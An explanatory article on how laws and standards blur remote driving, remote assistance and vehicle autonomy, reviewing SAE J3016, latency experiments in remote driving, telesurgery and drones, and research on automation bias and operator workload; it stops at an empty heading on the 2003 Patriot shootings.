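# When law and policy treat teleoperation and autonomy as the same thing

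## Remote control, remote assistance and autonomy: what the terms mean

In teleoperation, or remote control, a person somewhere else directly commands a machine in real time over a communication link. In autonomy, the machine's own software chooses and carries out actions within set limits, without a person commanding each one. Either arrangement lets a machine work with nobody on board, and some machines switch between the two in the middle of a job. Engineers mostly distinguish between the two, but laws, military directives and AI policies only sometimes do. When they don't, a rule that suits one arrangement also governs the other.

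A driverless taxi comes up behind a double-parked van and has to cross a double yellow line into the oncoming lane to get past. A person in an operations centre might watch the taxi's camera feeds and steer it round with a joystick. Or that person might look at the feeds and send an instruction to go round, leaving the taxi's software to steer and brake. Or the software might plan and perform the manoeuvre without contacting anyone. Somebody on the pavement would see the taxi pause and then go round the van with nobody in the driver's seat, and could not tell which of the three had happened.

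Barbara Wendling chaired the committee behind the main engineering vocabulary for automated driving, which SAE International publishes. In SAE's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), she used the van to explain the first two cases. She said the taxi is at Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation with the joystick, and at Level 4 with the instruction. At least one company runs cars that can be in all three states. According to TechSpot's *Tesla admits remote humans can sometimes take control*, Tesla told US Senator Ed Markey that its software normally drives. Tesla said that when other interventions have failed, remote staff may take direct control of a car moving at 2 mph or less and then drive it at up to 10 mph.

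### The working terms

Teleoperation of a road vehicle means remote driving, in which a person outside the vehicle steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. In remote assistance, a distant person gives a self-driving vehicle information or advice while its software keeps driving. Supervisory control is a broader term that was in use before it was applied to cars. A person sets goals, watches, and can step in while the machine does the moment-to-moment work. It overlaps with remote assistance and differs mainly in that a supervisor is supposed to be watching, while an assistant may be waiting for a call.

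A fairly good practical test for telling remote driving from remote assistance is to ask what happens if the remote person stops responding. If they were driving the car, it no longer has a driver, but if they were only assisting, the software is still driving. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that under its safety requirements, if nobody answers a truck's request for help, the software should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

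None of these terms has a settled meaning outside the industry, and some lack one even within it. Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, reviewed the literature for a British trial project and found that companies, academics and journalists had no common understanding of "remote operation", "remote supervision", "remote control" or "remote driving". US state laws often used such terms without explicitly defining them. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the vocabulary that Wendling's committee wrote, avoids "teleoperation" because the literature defines it inconsistently. It also avoids "autonomous", partly because a car that depends on outside data or help is not self-sufficient, and partly because autonomy in law means self-government, which no driving software has. It avoids "control" because lawyers and control engineers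 mean such different things by it.

### Remote driving and remote assistance in J3016

The standard is based on one concept, the dynamic driving task, which is all the real-time work of driving: steering, managing speed, watching the road and responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It does not include choosing a destination. The international edition, previewed in iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, has the same technical content, but ISO, the international standards organisation, has marked it for revision.

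Driving automation, in this vocabulary, means hardware and software performing some or all of that task on a sustained basis. The levels run from 0 to 5 and record how the work is split:

- At Level 0 a human does all of it.
- At Levels 1 and 2 software handles steering or speed, or both, while a human watches the road and completes the task.
- At Level 3 an automated driving system performs the whole task, but a person must be ready to take over on request.
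- At Level 4 the system also deals with its own failures, within limited conditions such as one city centre.
- At Level 5 those limits on conditions disappear.

Remote driving means that a remote driver performs part or all of the driving task, or the fallback, in real time. The fallback is the response when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for. Remote assistance means giving a driverless vehicle "information or advice" when it encounters a situation it cannot handle. In one of the standard's examples, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through its cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. In another, the assistant even supplies a whole new path around roadworks. Both count as assistance because the software still steers, brakes and monitors the road for hazards.

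A note to the definition reads, "Remote driving is not driving automation." This is because the levels measure how much of the driving is done by software, and moving the human from the driver's seat to a remote desk doesn't change that amount. A car steered from a desk with no support features switched on is therefore at Level 0. If the remote driver switches on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead, the car is at Level 1.

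Wendling put the joystick taxi at Level 3 because the level applies to the automated feature and its design, and a system that relies on a distant person to take over when it gets stuck is a Level 3 system. That person is a "remote fallback-ready user" until they take the joystick, and a remote driver afterwards. Her example is simpler than the standard, though. J3016 also describes a Level 4 delivery vehicle that breaks down, parks itself at the side of a campus road, and returns to its yard under a remote driver's control without losing its Level 4 status. The distinction depends on whether the system can always reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state, without human help. A taxi that can do this behind the van arguably stays at Level 4 even if somebody then steers it round.

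FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy, gives SAE's definition as the "current consensus". But in Britain, the national standards body BSI (2023) followed advice from the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government, and extended remote driving to include "monitoring the driving environment with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". On that wording, a person who spends a shift watching a video feed, ready to press a stop button, is driving the whole time, even if they never press it. Under J3016, whether that person is driving depends on whether the manufacturer designed the feature to need watching. SAE's committee says that manufacturers assign levels according to design intent, and that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level.

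The roles are also matters of design. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the public summary of the standard, gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on, but who still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". This is reasonable for a classification scheme but a poor guide to human oversight, which depends on whether a person can, in practice, understand, correct or stop what the machine does.

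Some cases are hard to classify. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, says its remote staff give advice and never drive. But The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo also told Markey that some US-based staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane, though it said this had happened only in training. Under SAE's definitions, whether that is advice or driving depends on whether the software keeps steering and watching for obstacles while the car creeps.

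### Where the person is, and who decides

Much of the confusion comes from running two questions together. One is where the human is. The other is who or what decides the machine's movements from moment to moment. SAE's own table of user roles keeps them apart, with one row for people in the vehicle, another for remote people, and columns for the level of automation. Reduced to its simplest form, and extended beyond cars, it looks like this:

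| | A human decides | Software decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Human on board** | An ordinary family car | An airport people mover carrying passengers |
| **Human remote** | A bomb-disposal robot | An empty robotaxi on its way to a pick-up |

SAE International points out that vehicles like the people mover in the right-hand column have run at Level 4 on enclosed tracks for decades.

"Driverless", as most people use it, and "unmanned" describe whether anyone is in the vehicle. "Automated" describes whether software or a person is driving. When a passenger gets out of a robotaxi, the car becomes empty but the software drives as before. When a remote employee takes over with a joystick, a person is driving, though the car looks the same from the street.

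The grid simplifies how real vehicles work. Some driving is shared, as when a car parks itself while its owner stands outside holding down a button on the key fob, ready to let go if a dog runs into the car's path. Under J3016, the owner is a remote driver because the owner is the one watching for hazards. This would be true even if the owner sat in the back seat, since "remote" in J3016 means only away from the driver's controls, whereas the British vocabulary requires the person to be beyond line of sight. Other vehicles are designed to switch between columns. *Remote Driving*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), distinguishes continuous remote driving, where a person drives the whole way, from event-based remote driving, where a self-driving vehicle calls for a remote driver only when something unusual happens.

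### Three ways a rule can merge the categories

The most obvious way to conflate teleoperation and autonomy is to define a machine by the absence of people on board, regardless of whether a person or software controls it. Aviation rules for "unmanned" aircraft do this when they put a drone that a pilot flies by hand in the same class as one that flies itself. SAE International rejects the word "unmanned" for road vehicles for this reason.

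A rule can also define the two arrangements separately and then impose the same duties on both, as French law does with driving licences. A French remote operator may activate the system, instruct it to perform or interrupt a manoeuvre, or approve one that it proposes, but the software does all the driving. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) explains that the operator must still hold a licence for that category of vehicle. This requirement places a driver's duty on somebody who does not drive. There may be good reasons for it, since judging whether a manoeuvre is sensible takes some knowledge of driving.

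The third way is to count any reachable human as oversight. Britain's 2019 code of practice for trials comes close. It allowed a remote operator to replace the safety driver in the car if the operator could have the same level of oversight, but Kalaiyarasan and colleagues found it unclear how anyone would demonstrate that. The then-current British vocabulary defined a remote operator as someone who oversees "some or all" of a vehicle's operation, which would cover both a person with a joystick and a person glancing at one of forty screens. The equal-oversight condition is sound, but without a way to check it, regulators can end up accepting the mere presence of a remote operator as evidence that it has been met.

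### What turns on the label

Whether a system is labeled remote control, remote assistance or autonomy can determine who its legal operator is. SAE International cautions that "driver" and "operator" may have legal meanings that differ from the technical ones, and a legislature can define the terms itself, as California's has. The operator might be the person working remotely, the company that dispatched the car, or someone else.

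Licence requirements also depend on this distinction. In its non-binding paper, the French ministry suggests deciding which operations centre staff need a licence by looking at what a driver would need to know or do in the roughly one second it takes to react to a danger. Talking to passengers or the police falls outside that second, so a colleague without a licence could perhaps do it. In the United States, Aurora's company policy requires remote assistants to hold a basic driver's licence, partly so that the company can check their driving records. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a similar requirement. Both companies maintain that these workers never drive the vehicles.

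Testing requirements also differ. The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles forbids the remote operator to drive. The French Ministry for Transportation notes that when a vehicle relies on such an operator, the assessment has to cover the operator overriding the system, misunderstanding it or being absent, as well as loss of the connection. A car that a person drives remotely needs a different legal basis, and Germany has had one for testing on public roads since 1 December 2025.

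Liability also depends on who or what was in control. If a person was steering when the taxi hit a cyclist, the natural question is whether that person drove carelessly, but if software was steering, the focus shifts to the company that built or ran it. If a remote assistant approved the manoeuvre and the software carried it out badly, both may be at issue, and the outcome may depend on whether local law treats the assistant or the software as the driver. Mislabelling a system creates a separate risk. Wendling warned that a company exposes itself to "serious liability" if it promises Level 3 but sells a system that needs constant human attention.

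## Experiments on delay: what a slow or broken link does to remote control

A remote driver reacts to a picture that is already out of date, and the driver's commands then take time to reach the vehicle. Researchers have studied the effects of these delays since the early 1960s, using robot arms, simulated cars and, more recently, real patients. Their results vary a lot with the task, and people who quote the figures often don't say whether the delay was one-way or round-trip.

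### The control loop

In a remotely driven car, one trip round the loop goes like this:

1. A camera on the car captures a frame. At 20 frames a second, something that happens just after one frame has to wait up to 50 ms for the next.
2. A computer in the car compresses the video so that it fits through a mobile connection.
3. The uplink carries the video from the car to the network and on to the operations centre.
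4. The operator's computer collects the data, decompresses it and draws the picture on a screen.
5. The operator notices something, decides what to do and moves the wheel or a pedal.
6. The operator's computer turns that movement into a command and sends it.
7. The downlink carries the command to the car.
8. Motors or hydraulics turn the wheels or apply the brakes.

The operator sees the effect only after steps 1 to 4 have happened again.

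Every step adds delay, so the total is more than the network's round trip, as *Low latency communication over commercially available LTE and remote driving* (2022) points out for 4G connections. The equipment at either end can matter more than the network. In *Driving Through the Network* (2026), Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer measured 413 ms between a steering input and its result on the screen, in a simulator that used no mobile network. The same delay was only 67 ms in the simulator described in Neumeier's *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (2023).

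Latency also differs by direction. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports one-way latency over 4G of about 100 ms from the operator to the vehicle and 300 ms on the way back, probably because video requires much more data than steering commands. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots*, saw the same effect when they limited the link to a catheter robot to 30 megabits per second. Commands still arrived in 17 ms one way, but the video took 87 ms.

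Variable delay could be worse than constant delay. A driver can adapt to a constant lag by starting each turn a little early and straightening up before the video catches up. If the lag keeps changing, a driver who does this will sometimes turn too early and sometimes too late. Engineers can even out the lag by delaying every video frame as much as the slow ones, but this increases the average lag.

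### How far the machine travels in the meantime

Delayed video shows a moving car behind its true position by a distance equal to speed × delay. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), a 300 ms delay produces an error of 4.2 metres. At 10 mph (4.5 metres per second), the same delay produces an error of 1.3 metres.

The return path and the operator's reaction time add to this delay. The table uses the 4G figures above and the French transport ministry's rough estimate of one second for reaction time.

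| | At 50 km/h | At 10 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Picture arrives, 300 ms | 4.2 m | 1.3 m |
| Operator reacts, 1 second | 13.9 m | 4.5 m |
| Command arrives, 100 ms | 1.4 m | 0.4 m |
| Total before the brakes respond | about 19 m | about 6 m |

A driver in the car needs the second of reaction time too, so the link accounts for only 5.6 metres of the total at 50 km/h. A remote driver can make up for those metres by going slower. If both brake at 7 metres per second squared, which is firm braking on a dry road, the driver in the car stops from 50 km/h in about 28 metres, and the remote driver stops in the same distance from about 44 km/h. Neumeier designed software that uses this principle to recommend a speed, based on the current latency, the braking distance, the gap to the car ahead and how sharp the next bend is.

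Delay is harder to allow for by calculation in steering than in braking, because steering takes constant small corrections. A driver who sees the car drifting left turns right, sees no change for half a second, and turns further right. By the time the video shows the first correction, the second is already too much and the driver has to undo it, so a delay that would only lengthen an emergency stop can make the car weave.

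### Move and wait

The first experiments used delays far longer than any on a modern road link. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, had people pick up a small block with a simple remote arm that responded after 0, 1, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. The participants could see the arm directly, so these figures are the total round-trip delay. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators adopted the same strategy without instruction. They made a movement, stopped, waited to see where the arm had ended up, and made the next movement.

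With move-and-wait, the delay hardly reduces the operator's accuracy, and the time it adds is predictable. A job takes roughly as long as it would with no delay, plus the delay and a short reaction time for each pause. A job that takes 10 seconds with no delay and needs five pauses would take about 27 seconds with a 3.2-second delay and a 0.2-second reaction time.

Move-and-wait works because a block on a table stays where it is. A car at 50 km/h keeps moving while its driver waits, and so does the cyclist next to it. A remote driver can use something like move-and-wait only at very low speed and when the car can stop at any moment. This may be one reason the direct control Tesla described to Senator Markey has such low speed limits.

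Designers tend to give the machine more to do as delays get longer. Sheridan (1993), in *Space teleoperation through time delay*, reviewed thirty years of this research and described two main remedies. Predictive displays help the operator overcome the delay, for instance by drawing where the machine will be when the command arrives. Supervisory control leaves fast reactions, such as softening a robot arm's grip on contact, to software at the far end, while the human sets the goals. With a long enough delay, a remote-controlled machine therefore becomes partly autonomous, however the law classifies it.

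### The 300 ms limit and newer driving studies

The often-cited 300 ms limit comes from a 2019 experiment. Neumeier and five colleagues put 28 licensed drivers in a simulator with three monitors, a steering wheel and pedals. Each driver wove between pylons, followed a winding road and parked, with added round-trip delays of 0, 300 and 600 ms, half in each direction. The simulator itself added 67 ms to each round trip.

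With a round-trip delay of 300 ms, lane keeping was not significantly worse than with no delay, but people drove more slowly on the pylon course and turned the steering wheel further. At 600 ms, the median speed between the pylons fell from 20 to 15 km/h, people left the lane more often, and the median driver at some point turned the wheels as far as they would go. Parking was no worse at any delay, presumably because people park at about 4 km/h and can wait for the video to catch up.

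The researchers concluded that trained operators might cope with round trips below 300 ms, but this was a judgement, since none of their participants had any training. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues summarise the study as having tested delays of 150 ms and 300 ms and found 150 ms tolerable and 300 ms clearly harmful, without mentioning that both delays applied each way. A reader of that summary might well conclude that a 300 ms round trip is clearly harmful, when the original paper treats it as roughly the upper limit of what is acceptable.

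Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, asked ten volunteers to steer a simulated robot along a route by joystick. They delayed only the commands, by 0 to 500 ms in steps of 100 ms. Speed and accuracy both first dropped significantly between 200 and 300 ms. Brain activity changed earlier, between 100 and 200 ms, and levelled off at around 400 ms, which the researchers suggest as a maximum allowable delay. That limit seems odd, since driving was already measurably worse by 300 ms.

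In their own experiment, Trautmannsheimer and colleagues had 25 people drive a simulated route with problems that self-driving cars may need human help with, such as a rolling box, a construction site, pedestrians getting off a bus and a faulty railway crossing. They added 100 or 300 ms to a baseline delay of 413 ms and varied the video quality. With the longer delay, people reversed the direction of the steering wheel more often, as drivers do when they keep overcorrecting. Average speed barely changed as long as the video was reasonably good.

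The crash rate was 2.3 times as high with 300 ms of added delay as with 100 ms, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 7.55, so the true effect could be anything from a drop of about a third to a more than sevenfold increase. The researchers also report that heart rates rose with delay. This finding is hard to use because their results table shows longer gaps between heartbeats, which would mean a slower heart rate.

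"300 ms" means something different in nearly every one of these experiments:

| Experiment | Where the 300 ms was | Delay round the loop, without the human |
|---|---|---|
| Neumeier, shorter delay | 150 ms each way | about 367 ms |
| Neumeier, longer delay | 300 ms each way | about 667 ms |
| Chen and colleagues, mobile robot | Commands only | 300 ms plus the simulator's own delay |
| Trautmannsheimer and colleagues | Added to a slow baseline | about 700 ms |
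| Chen and colleagues, catheter robot | 300 ms each way | more than 600 ms |

The evidence that variable delay harms remote driving more than stable delay is weaker than intuition suggests. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which small, stable delays disrupted remote driving less than highly variable ones. Neumeier could not confirm this, but the comparison is poor because the variable-delay drive used a different road from the others. After that drive, 17 of the 28 participants complained of unpredictable delays. Nine also did so after driving with a constant 600 ms round trip, so people apparently can't always tell a variable delay from a long, constant one.

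### Surgery over long distances

Unlike remote driving, remote surgery has been compared with the ordinary way of doing the job in a randomised trial. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, assigned 72 patients in China to have a prostate or kidney operation by a surgeon at a console either in the same hospital or 1,000 to 2,800 km away. Surgeons in both groups used the same kind of robot. The trial tested whether remote surgery was "non-inferior", defined in advance as having a success rate no more than ten percentage points below that of local surgery.

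All 32 remote operations that went ahead succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. The one failure happened when equipment crushed a cable before the patient was under anaesthetic. After statistical adjustment, the success rate was two percentage points higher for remote surgery, with a 95% credible interval from three points lower to 15 points higher, well inside the margin.

This is good evidence that distance alone need not make remote control worse, but it does not show that surgeons can cope with substantial delay, because the mean network round trip ranged from only 20 to 47.5 ms. The connections were dedicated lines with a back-up, and every surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations. A local surgeon could also take over at a second console beside the patient. The surgical teams knew which group each patient was in and judged success themselves, though against criteria they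 had fixed beforehand.

Distance is a poor guide to delay. *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology* includes one case series with a total latency of 176 ms over a typical distance of 187 km and another with 171 ms over 3,000 km, both on 5G. The latencies may be similar partly because the teams measured different things.

The catheter experiment by Chen and colleagues is more informative about bad links. Eight clinicians and eight engineering students made 480 attempts to steer a guidewire through a transparent model of blood vessels, under 15 network conditions. Delay alone had little effect. Participants reached the target in 30 of 32 attempts with a one-way delay of 15 ms, and in just as many with 300 ms. They were not significantly slower with 20 to 80 ms of variation on top of a 200 ms one-way delay.

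Lost data bothered the clinicians much more. When the link dropped 5% of its packets, with the delay still at only 15 ms each way, 28 of 32 attempts succeeded, but all eight clinicians rated the connection unacceptable. When the researchers cut the capacity to 25 megabits per second, the video froze so badly that nobody could finish the task, and they left that condition out of the study. A legal limit on latency, like Germany's for remote driving, would not by itself rule out either link. Judging a link by whether people can finish the task would also be a mistake, since the clinicians mostly finished on a connection they would have refused to use on a patient.

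### Satellite links and military drones

Ground radio can't reach a drone beyond the horizon, so its crew usually controls it through a satellite. Communications satellites in geostationary orbit are about 36,000 km up. The command and the returning video each travel up and down once, about 144,000 km in total, which takes 480 ms at the speed of light. The delay is longer in practice. *Effects of Transmission Delay on Conversational Behavior on Echo-Free Telephone Circuits* (1971), a study of telephone calls, treats 600 ms as a typical round trip through one such satellite and 1,200 ms through two. Video processing adds further delay.

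This delay hardly matters at cruising height, because the autopilot holds the course and altitude that the pilot chooses. That is supervisory control, even though the aircraft is officially "remotely piloted". The delay matters more when the pilot lands by hand and has to correct for gusts a few metres above the runway. At 100 knots the aircraft covers about 31 metres in 600 ms, and a pilot correcting from a delayed picture risks the same overcorrection as a remote driver among the pylons.

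For this reason the US Air Force long split the job between two crews. One crew, at an airfield near the operating area, handled takeoff and landing over a direct radio link with almost no delay. Another, often in the United States, flew the rest of the mission by satellite. The other solution is to let the aircraft land itself, so that the fast corrections no longer cross the link. This makes the aircraft more autonomous during the most dangerous few minutes of the flight.

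The catheter study by Chen and colleagues tested a link modelled on a geostationary satellite connection, with a one-way delay of 250 ms that varied somewhat, packet loss set to 1%, and less bandwidth. Success fell to 25 of 32 attempts, and errors rose to about two per attempt, roughly three times the rate on the better links. A 300 ms delay on an otherwise clean link had done little harm, so most of the harm here probably came from the combination of delay and other faults, or from the damaged video.

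### What the screen leaves out

Even with a perfect link, a remote driver would see and feel less than a driver in the car. Cameras show only what they point at, and the remote driver can't lean forward to see round a parked lorry. The driver also can't feel the car tilt in a bend or shudder when a tyre slips, and has to infer these movements from the video. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024) links this reduced awareness, together with latency, to a high workload and more operator errors. In an earlier experiment cited by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, heavily compressed video also lengthened reaction times, which adds to the one second in the table above.

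Two participants in the catheter study told Chen and colleagues that they had listened to the robot's motors to judge when it was responding. They could hear the motors because the robot was in the same room, but a surgeon in another city could not.

In *Kraftfahrzeugführen in Teleoperation*, the German researchers Maag, Gary and Neukum (2025) asked what sort of person should drive vehicles remotely. They found hardly any published research on the question and relied mainly on interviews with 19 experts and rules from other kinds of vehicle operation. They recommend that remote drivers regularly drive a real vehicle, and that candidates take a separate test of how well they recognise relevant information on a screen. An ordinary driving test doesn't check that skill, so a licence is at best partial evidence that somebody can drive remotely.

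### When the link fails

If the link breaks and the machine isn't programmed to respond by itself, it either keeps following the last command or does nothing. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 metres every second. So a remotely driven vehicle needs an onboard timer that restarts with each valid command and triggers an automatic response when it runs out.

The length of the timer is a compromise. With a limit of 100 ms, an ordinary interruption in a mobile network could make the car brake in the middle of traffic. With a limit of a second, the car travels 14 metres with nobody driving before it reacts. In war, an enemy may jam the link for as long as possible, so a machine that can only stop and wait is of limited use.

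The right response to a lost link depends on the machine. A surgical robot can hold still while the local surgeon moves to the other console. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so drones typically circle or fly home on a route set in advance. A car can brake in its lane, which takes very little software, but a stationary car on a motorway is dangerous. Pulling over to the hard shoulder is safer, but the car must find the shoulder, check that it is empty and steer there, which is a large part of what an automated driving system does.

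A frozen picture is in some ways worse than a complete break. Commands may still be getting through, so the timer in the car never runs out, while the operator sees a road that was empty three seconds ago but may not be now. To catch this, the system also has to check how old the picture is, and warn the operator or stop the car when the picture is too old.

So no sensible remotely driven car is purely remote-controlled. One that simply brakes when the link fails would probably still count as Level 0, because an emergency stop isn't the sustained control that SAE's definition of driving automation requires. But how well the car stops itself may matter more than its level to somebody on the road behind it.

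### Simulators, students and empty roads

Most of the driving results come from simulators, where nobody can get hurt, so people may take risks they would avoid on a street. Neumeier and his colleagues included no other traffic. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues recruited mainly around a university, and their participants' average age was 27. Their simulated link had a steady delay, without the handovers between masts that a moving car goes through. A fixed simulator seat is realistic, though, since a remote driver's seat doesn't move either.

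Studies with 10 to 28 people can detect large effects, but a finding of "no significant difference" may just mean that the study was too small to detect one. This matters most for crashes. In the simulator study with 25 people, the estimated rate in the reference condition was about 0.28 crashes per drive. Crashes are far rarer on real roads, so this figure is almost useless for estimating crash rates there, and a real-road comparison would need a vast number of journeys.

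Trained operators would probably do better than these beginners, but real mobile networks, rain and impatient drivers would make the job harder, and nobody can work out the net effect from the existing data. None of these driving experiments tested the equal-oversight condition in Britain's trial code, which would require putting remote operators and in-car safety drivers on the same streets, in traffic, with the remote operators relying on a working mobile network.

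## Experiments on automation bias: what happens when a person supervises machines

As software takes over more of the work, a remote operator spends less time steering and more time approving and watching. Some systems propose an action and wait for approval, while others act unless somebody stops them. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, points out in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that automation generally changes people's work without removing the need for them. The new job can be harder than it looks, because the person has to stay ready to disagree with a machine that is nearly always right.

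Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and warn that it erodes the user's ability to control the system. The EU's AI Act also mentions it by name. It leads to two kinds of error:

- In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice, for example by approving a path that leads a car into wet concrete.
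- In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, for example a car that has stopped on a railway crossing without raising an alert.

A remote assistant can also give the machine wrong information, as one did when a Waymo car in Austin encountered a school bus, but that is an ordinary human mistake.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

The best-known experiment is by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?* They put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. Half had only the instruments, and half also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the instruments stayed correct when it was wrong. Students with the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to report, compared with 3% for students without it. When the computer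 recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

These figures cover only the moments when the computer failed. Suppose it misses one event in 100, and people deal correctly with every event it reports. They would then miss about 0.4% of all events, compared with 3% without the computer. On these numbers, the computer increases omissions only if it misses more than about 7% of events. So automation can make the whole system safer even when an experiment finds severe automation bias.

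Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation worst when other tasks compete for their attention, as they normally do for someone supervising several vehicles.

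Their conclusion about training is a little too sweeping. In an experiment comparing two-person crews with people working alone, Skitka and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Adding a second person reduced neither type of error. Training can probably teach people to question a recommendation on the screen, but when the machine misses something, there is no recommendation to question. Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" can mislead designers, because several mechanisms produce the same behaviour and training does not address all of them.

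None of these participants operated a remote vehicle. A pilot can compare a computer's advice with separate instruments, whereas a remote assistant may rely on the same cameras as the car's software. If mud on a lens keeps the software from detecting a cyclist, the assistant may not see the cyclist either. The bias could therefore do more harm in remote work, but the cockpit experiments can't be used to estimate how much more.

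### Does knowing more about AI help?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a much larger survey experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, and they could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

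People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their understanding. In their view, beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts trust it about as much as they should.

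The switching rates alone don't establish this, because they count a switch the same way whether the AI corrected a mistake or caused one. The people who knew the most about AI also switched less often than the beginners, which makes them look more averse to AI rather than better balanced. More convincing evidence comes from the people who had done badly in the practice rounds. As their background in AI increased, the share of their switches that corrected a wrong answer, rather than replacing a right one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

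The task was also very hard. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who are practically guessing have good reason to take advice, so the survey provides little evidence about whether trained operators would give up a sound judgement of their own. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the relatively junior personnel who identify aircraft, but those personnel have practised identifying them.

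Horowitz (2026), writing about AI and nuclear stability, expects automation bias to become less likely as knowledge and experience of AI grow. In a medical trial, however, doctors trained in AI were still misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who saw only correct chatbot advice scored about 85% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73%. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

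### Watching machines that rarely need help

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings et al., 2013), volunteers spent four hours supervising a simulated group of unmanned vehicles that needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted for almost half the time, and their attention declined over the session.

But distraction did not always mean poor performance. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. The second-best scored only 1% below the best by checking the screen periodically and doing other things in between. This strategy works when the vehicles need help at fairly regular intervals and can wait a little. It would work less well for a supervisor who has to catch one unannounced failure in a month of uneventful shifts.

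In an earlier paper, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), Cummings argued that time pressure makes the bias worse, because people who already have an answer from a computer tend not to look for evidence against it. She advised against high levels of automation for urgent decisions in changing conditions, such as those in military command. This advice is difficult for designers to follow, since people may be too slow to make urgent decisions without help.

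### How many machines one person can supervise

The answer depends mainly on two averages. Neglect time is how long a machine can safely go without attention. Interaction time is how long each intervention takes. Olsen and Goodrich, two computer scientists, used these measures in 2003 to estimate the largest number of machines that one person can handle:

number of machines = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

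The 1 in the formula counts the machine the person is currently attending to. A remotely driven car has a neglect time of almost zero, so the formula gives one car per driver. This is the main economic reason to prefer remote assistance over remote driving.

Suppose a robotaxi runs for 18 minutes on average between requests for help, and each request takes two minutes. The formula gives 18 ÷ 2 + 1 = 10 cars. But one person can serve ten cars without delay only if each request arrives just as the previous one ends, which would keep that person busy every minute of the shift.

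Real requests overlap. If both the gaps between requests and the time each one takes vary randomly around these averages, standard queueing theory gives the following:

| Cars per operator | Requests that find the operator busy | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | about 1 minute |
| 10 | 78% | about 4 minutes |

Sharing a larger fleet among several operators shortens these waits, because any operator who is free can take the next request. It doesn't help much when many cars need help for the same reason. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights and all ten of an operator's cars request help at once, the last one waits 18 minutes. Nine other operators can't shorten that wait if each has ten cars that need help too.

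Operators also take time to notice a problem and understand it. In a drone simulation, Cummings and Mitchell (2008, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*) found that including waiting times cut the predicted number of aircraft one person could control by up to 67%. The largest delays came from operators losing track of the situation rather than from queues. Even when operators had to handle only exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36%.

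The formula also covers only the interventions that somebody knows are needed. If a car makes a mistake and doesn't report it, a person has to be watching that car to catch it. An operator who checks 40 screens in turn for five seconds each returns to the same screen every 200 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 2.8 km in that time. A staffing ratio adequate for answering calls can therefore provide almost no protection against errors of omission.

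### The Patriot shootings of 2003

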